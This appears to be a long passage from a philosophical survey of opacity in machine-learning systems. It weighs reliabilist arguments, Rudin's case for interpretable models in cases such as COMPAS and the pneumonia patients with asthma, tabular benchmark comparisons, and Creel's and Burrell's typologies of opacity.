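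The objection that a system might choose treatments without asking patients what they want has little to do with opacity, because a program that anyone could read would raise the same problem. The objection is therefore weaker where patients' wishes hardly vary. For example, a hospital that automatically files low-scoring X-rays as normal has to weigh missed tumours against needless scans, but doctors and patients could agree on the cut-off in advance instead of discussing every X-ray.

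Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They distinguished being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers* (2021), agreed that it was still an open question how much weight such systems should have in treatment decisions. They said doctors need not be programmers, but should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. A doctor can do this for a chemotherapy dose because she knows the usual range, but it is harder when a system is useful because it detects things that doctors miss.

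Blackman reviews the wider medical debate and finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. So even in medicine, where the argument from good results is most persuasive, it has won more support for using opaque systems to give advice than for letting them make decisions automatically.

### Whether people are any less opaque

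If opacity disqualified a decision-maker, it might disqualify people too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may form an opinion of an applicant within seconds, partly from his clothes, and later give his income as the reason for her decision. She may sincerely believe this, because people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards.

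Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of automated decisions should resemble the ones people give each other, which mention beliefs, aims and the main considerations. They do not oppose a right to explanation, but they see little use in demanding an account of a network's internal workings, since nobody asks a judge to explain a ruling by describing her brain.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces this argument to two premises. The first is that opaque systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Psychological research offers some support for the idea that people apply a double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry less about human decisions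 because they wrongly believe they understand those decisions.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that there is a double standard but argue that it can be justified. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which pushed the nose down. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. An explanation in human terms, such as that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply, would not have helped. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can redesign software far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so people bear more responsibility for how software behaves and should hold it to a higher standard by default.

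This is a good argument for disclosing whatever people can find out about a design. It applies much less to opacity that nobody can remove, because designers then have nothing comparable to disclose. Günther and Kasirzadeh also allow exceptions to the higher standard, for example where it would block a powerful but opaque system that could bring a breakthrough.

Their other argument applies directly to such networks. Suppose a network determines whether a picture contains a dog by multiplying and dividing the values of several pixels in a way that matches no ordinary concept. Even though the network works properly, nobody can truthfully say that it looked for four legs or a tail, which is the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

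Although people sometimes invent the reasons they give for their decisions, others can still check those reasons. If a judge says she refused bail because the defendant had fled twice before, an appeal court can check whether he did and whether that justifies the refusal, even if her real motive was different. If a network gives only a score, the court has no stated reason to check.

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) suggests comparing opaque systems with experts instead of ordinary people. A person can reasonably leave home because meteorologists forecast a hurricane, even if she could not follow their calculations. Ross argues that people mostly want transparency as a sign that they can trust a process, so other signs of trustworthiness might serve the same purpose. The comparison helps explain why a patient may rely on a system she does not understand. But other meteorologists can examine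 a forecast and object to the reasoning behind it, while even specialists may be as unable as a layperson to follow a large network's calculations.

### Reliable for whom

Reliabilism tells people to trust a process that is usually right, but the same process can be usually right for most people and often wrong for some. Suppose a network is right in 95 percent of all cases but only 60 percent of the time for a group that makes up 5 percent of cases. Its accuracy for everyone else, x, follows from the overall figure:

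0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × x = 0.95, so x = 0.92 / 0.95, or about 96.8 percent.

Of 10,000 cases, 500 come from the group, and the network gets 200 of those wrong. It gets 300 of the other 9,500 wrong, so the group accounts for 40% of the errors despite making up only 5% of the cases.

A doctor about to use the network on a member of this group could put its reliability at either 95 percent or 60 percent. Both figures are correct, because they describe different sets of cases. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such sets the reference-class problem.

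A reliabilist can reply that a system's reliability is always relative to a range of cases. Durán allows for this by requiring an "appropriate range" and by accepting that a system may be reliable only locally. The example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. On this reply, a doctor who knows that her patient belongs to the group should use the 60 percent figure. The hospital could send the group's cases to a person and let the network decide the rest.

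The reply works for groups that someone has identified and tested, but every patient belongs to many groups at once. This patient may also be over 80 and have had her X-ray taken on an old machine. If the hospital has tested only four such patients and the network was right about three, the 75 percent accuracy rate means very little. A group containing only this patient would have an accuracy rate of either 0 or 100 percent, and nobody would know which until her diagnosis was settled.

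A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest group that has enough cases and differs from others in ways that affect the system's accuracy. Opacity makes this harder, because people who cannot read a system's rule have to guess which groups to test. They can therefore be less sure that an opaque system is reliable for a particular person than its overall figure suggests, though this does not refute reliabilism.

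Overall accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Durán notes Humphreys's concern about errors too rare to affect the statistics but still serious. A network that is right about 99 films in 100 may be unfit to clear patients if the films it gets wrong usually show fast-growing tumours.

### Which scientific aims opacity obstructs

The case for relying on opaque systems is easier to make in science, where nobody's prison sentence or medical treatment may depend directly on a result. Peters (2024) observes in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists who draw general conclusions from limited evidence always risk being wrong, even when they don't use AI. Requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's output may therefore be unusually strict.

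*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* argues that opacity impairs scientists' control only for a narrow set of aims. Its main example is cancer genomics, the study of the genetic changes in tumours. A biologist who wants to explain how a cancer develops has to connect the parts of a model to particular genes and processes, and show how these affect one another. She cannot do this with a large network. But she can use the network to sort tumours into types without knowing what its parts represent, because she can compare its groups with clinical and laboratory measurements to see whether they mark stable conditions.

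Scientists also keep control of many choices about the network. They select the data and decide which mistakes matter more. For example, they can train a network to miss fewer tumours and accept more false alarms.

The distinction between explaining and classifying is useful, but "narrow" understates what scientists lose. The chapter itself describes explaining mechanisms as the goal molecular biologists set for their discipline. It also describes networks that classify medical images using irrelevant information accidentally recorded in them, a fault researchers find hard to anticipate. Opacity can therefore cause trouble for classification too, unless researchers check the results against measurements that are independent of that irrelevant information.

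The chapter also warns that relying on these tools may gradually change scientists' aims. Because networks are good at prediction and classification, biologists who use them may put those aims ahead of explanation. A laboratory could get better at classifying tumours while doing less to find out how they arise.

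## The case for using models that people can read

A hospital deciding whether to restrict an opaque network or rely on it has already chosen an opaque network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that this choice is often unnecessary for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she called it a myth that accuracy always comes at the expense of interpretability. If a readable model is just as accurate, people can get equally good results and also see the reasons for them.

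How simple an interpretable model has to be depends on the subject. For a table of facts about people, Rudin usually looks for a model with few factors, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. For example, a bank's customers could understand a loan model with five factors, but not one with 2,000.

### Why not explain the opaque model instead

Many developers keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, often a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful. If the simple model gave the same answer as a bank's opaque model for every possible loan applicant, the bank could use the simple model alone. If the two agree about only 90 percent of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 percent.

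Even when a simpler model gives the same answers as the original, it may reach them for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its model used race as well as age and criminal record, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a simple model that handles them too crudely can match COMPAS's scores better by using race, even if COMPAS does not. This is a problem for Vredenburgh's proposal to use a simpler model with matching outputs to state a network's general rules, because people could get the wrong reasons from the simpler model.

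Rudin's argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model, and less well against explanations of a single decision. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that the network would have approved her loan if she had owed $1,000 less, and can prove it by running the network again. Rudin thinks such explanations are generally not enough for serious decisions. A judge, for example, may know something about a crime that is not in the database, and such an explanation does not help her decide how much that information should change the risk score.

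### Three rules against a commercial score

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
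3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program searches for the list that minimises

(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of adding a rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports a test with λ set at 0.005, so that an extra rule had to reduce errors by at least half a percentage point. Across ten test sets, the lists were right about 66.5 percent of people on average. COMPAS was right about 66.0 percent, counting medium and high scores as predictions of arrest. The difference is too small to favour either.

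The extra factors may do harm because, as Rudin points out, clerks make typing errors when entering them. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent.

The rules were readable but still unfair. Both methods wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people. The first rule also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even those with no record. But a defence lawyer can see that rule and argue that nobody should stay in jail because of his age and sex.

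COMPAS is an imperfect example of opacity that nobody can remove because, according to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it. Comparing COMPAS with a three-rule model is therefore a good argument against buying a secret score, but it cannot show that three rules could replace a neural network.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin's general argument begins with the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error L(f) is close to that of the best model, f*:

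L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where ε is the extra error that people are willing to accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one whose predictions differ from its own by at most a small amount, δ. Suppose also that the Rashomon set contains some complex model and every model within δ of it. Then the set also contains a simple model, which is therefore almost as accurate as the best model. If the set contains several such regions that don't overlap, it must contain at least one simple model in each.

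The argument fails if no simple model is nearly as accurate as the complex one. A rule about a few pixels, for example, will not recognise birds nearly as well as a neural network does.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin adds that large Rashomon sets come from noise. Two men of the same age with the same record may leave prison on the same day, and only one may be arrested again. No model can use those facts to predict which one it will be, so a more complex model would gain little accuracy. A photograph of a chair, by contrast, always shows a chair, and models can be improved until they are almost never wrong. Chest X-rays fall somewhere in between, since a large tumour may be obvious while a faint shadow could be a tumour or a scar.

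People can test for a large Rashomon set before they search for a simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different methods on the data and checking whether they perform about equally well. Different methods did so in a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants were told to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, that classifies about 72 percent of the FICO cases correctly, which is comparable to the best opaque methods.

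### The pneumonia patients with asthma

People can also find and correct faults in a model they can read. The asthma case that London discusses is the best-known example. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trace it to an American project in the mid-1990s that aimed to help hospitals admit pneumonia patients at high risk of dying and treat the rest at home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of records, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors. AUC here measures how well a model separates the patients who died from those who survived.

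The researchers found the asthma pattern through another program, which learned readable rules. A hospital that followed the program's asthma rule might have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had made their risk look low.

The researchers assumed that the networks had picked up the same pattern, because they had learned from the same kind of records. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they worried that there might be other such patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It also linked asthma to lower risk, but they could correct this by changing one number.

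That caution made predictions less accurate. A model with an AUC of 0.77 ranks a patient who died at lower risk than one who survived 23 times in 100, compared with 14 times in 100 for a model with an AUC of 0.86.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried to avoid this cost with a generalised additive model, which calculates a patient's chance of dying, p, from

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

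Here β₀ is a starting value and each fⱼ is a curve showing how one measurement, xⱼ, raises or lowers the risk. For example, the curve for age rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. This difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The last terms cover pairs of measurements that matter in combination, and doctors can view each as a coloured map. The model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

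Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also tested the method on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUC figures were:

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
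| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects earlier ones) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On these pneumonia records, the neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02, so the additive model closed most of that gap. Caruana and colleagues did not report testing the model on the other set of records, where the networks' lead was 0.09.

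The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time anyone could see it on a graph. Doctors could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. On the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, probably because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease and suggests that the original neural network had learned some of these patterns without anyone knowing.

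This is strong evidence that readable models can make hospitals safer, but the method depends on readers who know what to expect. Doctors noticed the asthma term because they knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have missed a false pattern that looked plausible. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem with the asthma term, because patients with asthma did die less often in the old records. A corrected model might score slightly worse on those records than the faulty one.

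### How readable models compare on tables

The evidence for Rudin's view is best for data in tables, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared newer additive models with opaque ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

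A large medical comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 Americans had ever had a heart attack. After they removed two factors that could reveal the diagnosis, such as an earlier chest scan, every model's AUC was between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model like Caruana's, had an AUC of 0.8430. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the most accurate model took about 19 minutes.

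The additive model, using the same cut-off for everyone, detected 89.0 percent of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4 percent of the women's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see how the model used sex, and they edited those terms. Deleting them reduced the average gap from 12.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Some gap remained because other factors still carried information about sex. A further adjustment for each sex reduced it to about 1 point. However, setting separate cut-offs for men and women did almost as well and also worked for an opaque model, so readability helped people understand the fault but was not needed to fix it.

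A broader benchmark is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, chose 51 datasets from real applications and ranked models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

*TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the ranking from October 2026. The best version of the explainable boosting machine had a rating of 1,254. CatBoost, a popular kind of boosted trees, had a rating of 1,400, and the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, had 1,957. By the rating formula, CatBoost would beat the readable model on about 70 percent of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98 percent.

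These results count against Rudin's claim in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems, because many of the leading models are now neural networks pretrained to handle new tables. But Elo measures how often a model wins, not by how much. On average, the readable model's gap to the best method on each dataset was about 21 percent, compared with 17 percent for CatBoost. If error means the distance from a perfect AUC of 1, a gap of 20 percent could be the difference between 0.900 and 0.920, which might matter a great deal to a cancer clinic but very little to a shop.

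The benchmark also cannot detect faults like the asthma rule. Erickson and colleagues chose tables suited to a random split into training and test rows, so a misleading pattern in the training rows usually appears in the test rows too, and a model that learns it scores better.

The accuracy gap between readable and opaque models is likely to be larger when many factors matter only in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data, although they remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. The gap also depends on which readable model is used. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, close to the 0.716 of an opaque model. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and an opaque model 0.942. Billa and colleagues compared readable methods on 216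 datasets and found that none was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. An organisation therefore has to try several before it concludes that it needs an opaque model, and methods that search for very small models can take much longer to train.

Some developers make only part of a system readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a system that bases each prediction on past cases and shows how much weight each case received. Its average accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.87 percent, compared with 83.33 percent for the best version of the opaque system it adapts. A loan officer could see which earlier borrowers counted most, but a neural network still computes how similar they are to the applicant.

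### Images and text

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours, so a short list of rules about pixels is useless. For images, Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with training examples. To identify a sparrow, it might match the bird's head and throat to those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. Rudin reported in 2018 that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

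A similar system for X-rays could show a radiologist that a shadow resembles a known tumour. She could reject the comparison if the match was obviously bad. But she could not read how the network computed the similarity, so the system would offer a weaker kind of interpretability than a list of three rules does.

Developers are now trying to build language models that are interpretable from the start. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys approaches such as dividing a model into separate modules or linking its parts to concepts that people understand. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that such models typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

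The gap between readable and opaque models may be narrowing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. They first labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The model passes its calculations through a layer that represents these concepts before it chooses a word, so developers can see how much each concept contributed to the choice. Developers can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

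Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, adding the concepts reduced performance by a roughly constant amount as computing power increased a thousandfold. These results are encouraging, but Madsen and colleagues did not compare the model with the leading commercial systems. The concepts also explain only the last stage of the calculation. An ordinary opaque network still determines which concepts apply, and part of the output does not pass through any named concept.

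### When no readable model is good enough

Rudin suggests two possible laws. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Either law would make organisations look for a readable model, which many don't do now. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that most people who use machine learning never try to build one. The paper argues that opaque models should be allowed in high-stakes decisions only if they are "absolutely necessary", and expresses doubt that they ever are. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never found a high-stakes task that required a completely opaque model. That may still be true of predicting rearrest, but it is harder to argue for reading X-rays, because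 complex networks now perform much better on images.

A ban would also have to define "equally well". Suppose a network misses 10 tumours in 100 and the best readable model misses 12. Taken literally, the ban would allow the network, even though some hospitals might accept two more missed tumours in every 100 to have a model whose faults they could find. A legislature might reasonably give up more accuracy than that so that prison sentences come with reasons.

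If a thorough search finds no readable model that is good enough, Rudin's ban no longer applies. The ban also does not limit the opaque model to giving advice, so the hospital would still have to decide whether its network may clear patients without a radiologist.

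## The case for asking which kind of opacity is present

A hospital that cannot find a good enough readable model may still be able to remove some of its network's opacity, but it first has to know where the opacity comes from. A bank's customers may be unable to follow its loan model because the bank keeps the model secret. A climate model's code may be fully public, yet even the scientists who wrote it may be unable to understand the model. Disclosure would help the customers but not the scientists, who already have the code. Some philosophers therefore reject both a general restriction on opaque systems and a general permission to use them. Eric Schliesser observes in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* that the cause of opacity may vary with the context and the person, so policy should pay attention to the source.

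### Secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. A company or government may keep a system secret. People may lack the technical skill to understand it, just as most bank customers couldn't understand 10,000 lines of the bank's code. Even experts with full access may fail to follow a learned model, because training finds patterns across a huge number of variables at once, while people reason with a few concepts whose meanings they know.

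Once the bank has published its model, an independent expert can explain the code to customers who cannot read it. But if the model works in a way that does not match human reasoning, the expert will have as much trouble understanding it as the customers do.

A simple test for secrecy is whether anyone has the missing information. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes institutions that tell a person only that the system has decided, even when the institution could find out why. A bank that does this can explain its decisions and should do so, so it would make little sense to bar it from automating them on the ground that nobody can explain them.

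### The rule, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and focuses on opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge they may lack: functional transparency (knowing the algorithm), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries out the algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened in a particular run, with its data and hardware).

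Suppose a clinic's program lists patients from oldest to youngest. A receptionist who knows that it sorts them by date of birth has functional transparency. She may still not know how the program works, because programmers can write a sorting program in many ways. If a patient born in 1946 appears at the bottom of Tuesday's list because a clerk typed 2046, she can't find the cause by studying the rule or the code. She has to look at the data the program received that day.

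Creel's example of structural opacity comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe. Its scientists calculated the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Knowing the model's equations had not been enough to reveal these errors, because they lay in how the software did the calculation. Such errors can stay hidden for years because the program still returns a plausible number. For example, a ready-made function for calculating integrals may accept a kind of data that it handles differently than the programmer expects, and give no warning.

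The scientists noticed a problem by comparing outputs, which they could have done without understanding either package. They needed to examine the code to find and correct the errors. The case shows that people can sometimes detect a fault without structural transparency, but that transparency helps them repair it. The comparison would have revealed nothing if both packages had contained the same error.

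Run opacity can come from hardware. When balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere, cosmic rays can strike the electronics and flip a stored 0 to a 1. If the computer stores the number 5 as 0101, a flip in the first digit turns it into 1101, which is 13. Someone could study the program without finding the fault, because the program is correct. Engineers use circuits that are harder to disturb and can detect and repair the flips that still occur.

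Run opacity can also come from data. To find out what an image-recognition network had learned to detect, Google researchers started with an image of random noise. They made two randomly altered versions, kept the one the network scored as closer to "dumbbell", and repeated this many times. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers suspected that the training data had no pictures of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They could correct this by retraining the network with pictures of dumbbells alone.

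Creel thinks the researchers would probably not have discovered the problem from the network's correct answers, because arms helped it recognise dumbbells in the training pictures. She adds that calling the arms a mistake was partly a judgment about what a dumbbell is. People make dumbbells to be lifted, so someone could argue that an arm belongs in the picture. Transparency let the researchers see what the network relied on, but they still had to decide whether that was acceptable.

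### Why one form of transparency does not bring the others

Humphreys expected that anyone who could break a program down into acceptable steps would also understand its overall rule. Creel disagrees. Neural networks are evidence for her view, because someone can trace every multiplication behind a score and still not know why the score is high.

In genetic programming, the gap between reading the code and knowing what rule it follows is even wider. A computer starts with many small programs, tests them on a task, and makes new programs by swapping and randomly altering pieces of the most successful ones. After many rounds, the winning program may be so long and strange that nobody can say what rule it follows, even though a person can read each line.

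Tracing a single result is not enough either. As Creel points out, a program might have one path that anyone could follow, such as one that immediately produces an error message, while every other path is too complicated to trace. It would be odd to call that program transparent.

People can also learn something about a rule without learning how the code works. LIME, a method of post-hoc explanation, fits a simple model to an opaque system's outputs for cases close to the one in question. If the system diagnosed a patient with flu, LIME might list a sneeze, a headache and the absence of fatigue as the main factors. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency, limited to one decision. She admits that the original system never makes such a list, so Rudin's objection applies that a simple model can give the same outputs as an opaque one for different reasons. A LIME list is better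 treated as evidence about the rule than as knowledge of it. It can still show a doctor that something has gone wrong, for example if toe injuries appear among the reasons for diagnosing short sight.

A hospital that asks a manufacturer for "transparency" could receive the source code, a list from LIME of the features that most influenced a prediction, or a log of last week's scans, and still not learn what it wanted to know.

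### Creel's objection to using opaque systems as mere instruments

Humphreys wrote in 2004 that when opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. On this approach, people treat a model as an instrument and judge it by its results. Creel agrees that a record of success matters but thinks it is too early to give up on transparency.

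Part of her argument is that the people involved want transparency. Physicists have objected to an opaque filter for particle collisions, and doctors often refuse to use diagnostic programs that give no reasons, even ones shown to reduce errors. This is weak support, because the doctors may be wrong to refuse.

Creel's other reasons are better. Scientists often want to explain a phenomenon as well as predict it, and inputs and outputs alone do not reveal a mechanism, as in cancer genomics. People also need to find faults. When they can check a result only by computing it, as is often the case, access to the process may be their best chance of noticing that the instrument has failed.

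Creel's argument about faults is strongest when predictions can be checked only much later or never. A forecaster will know by tomorrow night whether her program correctly predicted tomorrow's rain, but a scientist who projects sea level in 2100 cannot wait to find out. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on results alone for the sea-level projection, but a much weaker one for the rain forecast.

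She proposes that people work out which form of transparency they need for a task and pursue that one, rather than demand full transparency, which she accepts is sometimes impossible. Someone worried about cosmic rays, for example, needs to know about the hardware but not about the philosophy of explanation.

### Fixes that accumulate in climate models

Climate models show how a system can become opaque to the people who wrote it by hand. A global model joins many smaller ones, such as models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and clouds. When the combined model does not work, programmers may add a kludge, a local fix that improves the results but has no theoretical basis.

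Suppose a climate model produces too much tropical rain, and a programmer reduces evaporation by 5 percent to make the rainfall look right. A colleague then adjusts the ocean component to suit the lower evaporation. Years later, someone finds and corrects the original fault, which was in how the model simulated clouds. The correction is sound, but the ocean results get worse because other parts of the model have come to depend on the reduced evaporation.

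Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this kind of history makes it "extremely difficult or even impossible" to understand such models analytically, that is, to know how much each component contributes to the model's successes and failures. The components also influence one another continually while the program runs, so scientists cannot study each one separately and add up the results. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2022) argues that kludges and similar adjustments are to some extent inevitable in complex simulations. These adjustments reduce what Creel calls functional transparency, because the tidy description of the model may no longer match the rule the program follows.

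O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that scientists do trace errors to particular components. When researchers at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research gave their model new emissions data, the surface temperatures it produced were too high. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and concluded that the main cause was the cloud-formation component, which responds to aerosols (tiny particles in the air). O'Loughlin adds that modellers sometimes rewrite large amounts of old code, so a fix need not be permanent.

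A defender of Lenhard and Winsberg could say that the researchers showed only that the cloud component caused trouble in combination with everything else. O'Loughlin answers that this objection would rule out every diagnosis, whatever scientists found. That is a fair answer, and "impossible" is too strong. "Extremely difficult" may still be right, given the 300 runs. In a recent international comparison, several models' predictions of long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide fell outside the consensus range, and *Fixing High ECS Models* says that finding out why is no easy task.

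O'Loughlin attributes more of the difficulty to the comparisons, which involve dozens of models from different institutions. Knowledge of each model is spread among many experts. If he is right, a climate centre could reduce some of the opacity by keeping better records of known faults and sharing them, without simplifying its model.

### Opacity that a better observer would not remove

Humphreys defined opacity in relation to a person, and many writers explain it by what that person cannot do. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning cannot be explained this way. He calls such opacity agent-neutral if it does not arise from the limits of the agent, meaning anyone who is trying to know something, and agent-independent if it does not respond to changes in those limits.

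Software with many branches is a possible example. A program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no choices has 2³⁰ possible paths, or about 1.07 billion, and each further choice doubles the number. Symons and Horner (2014) argue in *Software Intensive Science* that this complexity limits the usual techniques for correcting errors. Testing some paths may provide little evidence about the others. The number of paths is the same whoever examines the program, but a being that could check a trillion paths a second would finish quickly, so the opacity also depends on the observer's limits.

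Rice's theorem provides a clearer case of opacity that cannot be removed. If no procedure can settle a question about every program of some kind, a faster or cleverer observer who follows a procedure can't either. Lost information can have a similar effect. If a cosmic ray corrupts a number in a telescope's computer, and the computer overwrites that number without recording the error, even a perfect reasoner with the code may be unable to work out what happened.

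Opacity of this kind can sometimes be removed. Engineers can prevent the telescope's problem by fitting hardware that detects flipped digits, even though no training would let an astronomer reconstruct the original digits afterwards. Alvarado's claim is useful in practice because it implies that, if opacity comes from the system, an organisation should consider changing the system before it hires better analysts.

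### Doubt about the model and doubt about its link to the world

All these kinds of opacity concern what happens inside a computer, but a person could know everything that happens there and still doubt that the result is true. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls this the external problem. It depends on "link uncertainty", or how little independent evidence connects a model with what it is meant to represent. The internal problem is whether an explanation extracted from a model is faithful to how the model works.

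Sullivan compares two neural networks built in roughly the same way. One distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. The other was meant to identify people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and its makers hoped to support a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences orientation. The networks are about equally opaque, but doctors already have much evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, while the supposed connection between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Tracing more of the second network's calculations would not supply the missing evidence.

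The second network also had an internal problem. Its makers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, and found that the network relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle. So even if its answers were often right, they did not support the makers' intended conclusion about the shape of the face.

Higher stakes make both problems harder to solve. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", and many hold that people need more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Past claims that faces reveal character helped people justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan therefore demands stronger independent evidence for the orientation network than for one that reads handwritten numbers, and better proof that any explanation of it is faithful. If researchers could choose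 between a reliable method of explanation and a less reliable one that took fewer resources, high stakes would oblige them to use the more reliable one.

In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), Sullivan applies the distinction to the pneumonia network that Caruana and colleagues discussed. A complete account of the network's calculations would not have made it safe to send asthma patients home. But researchers discovered that danger by reading another model's rules, so looking inside a model can be the quickest way to learn that its link to the world is weak.

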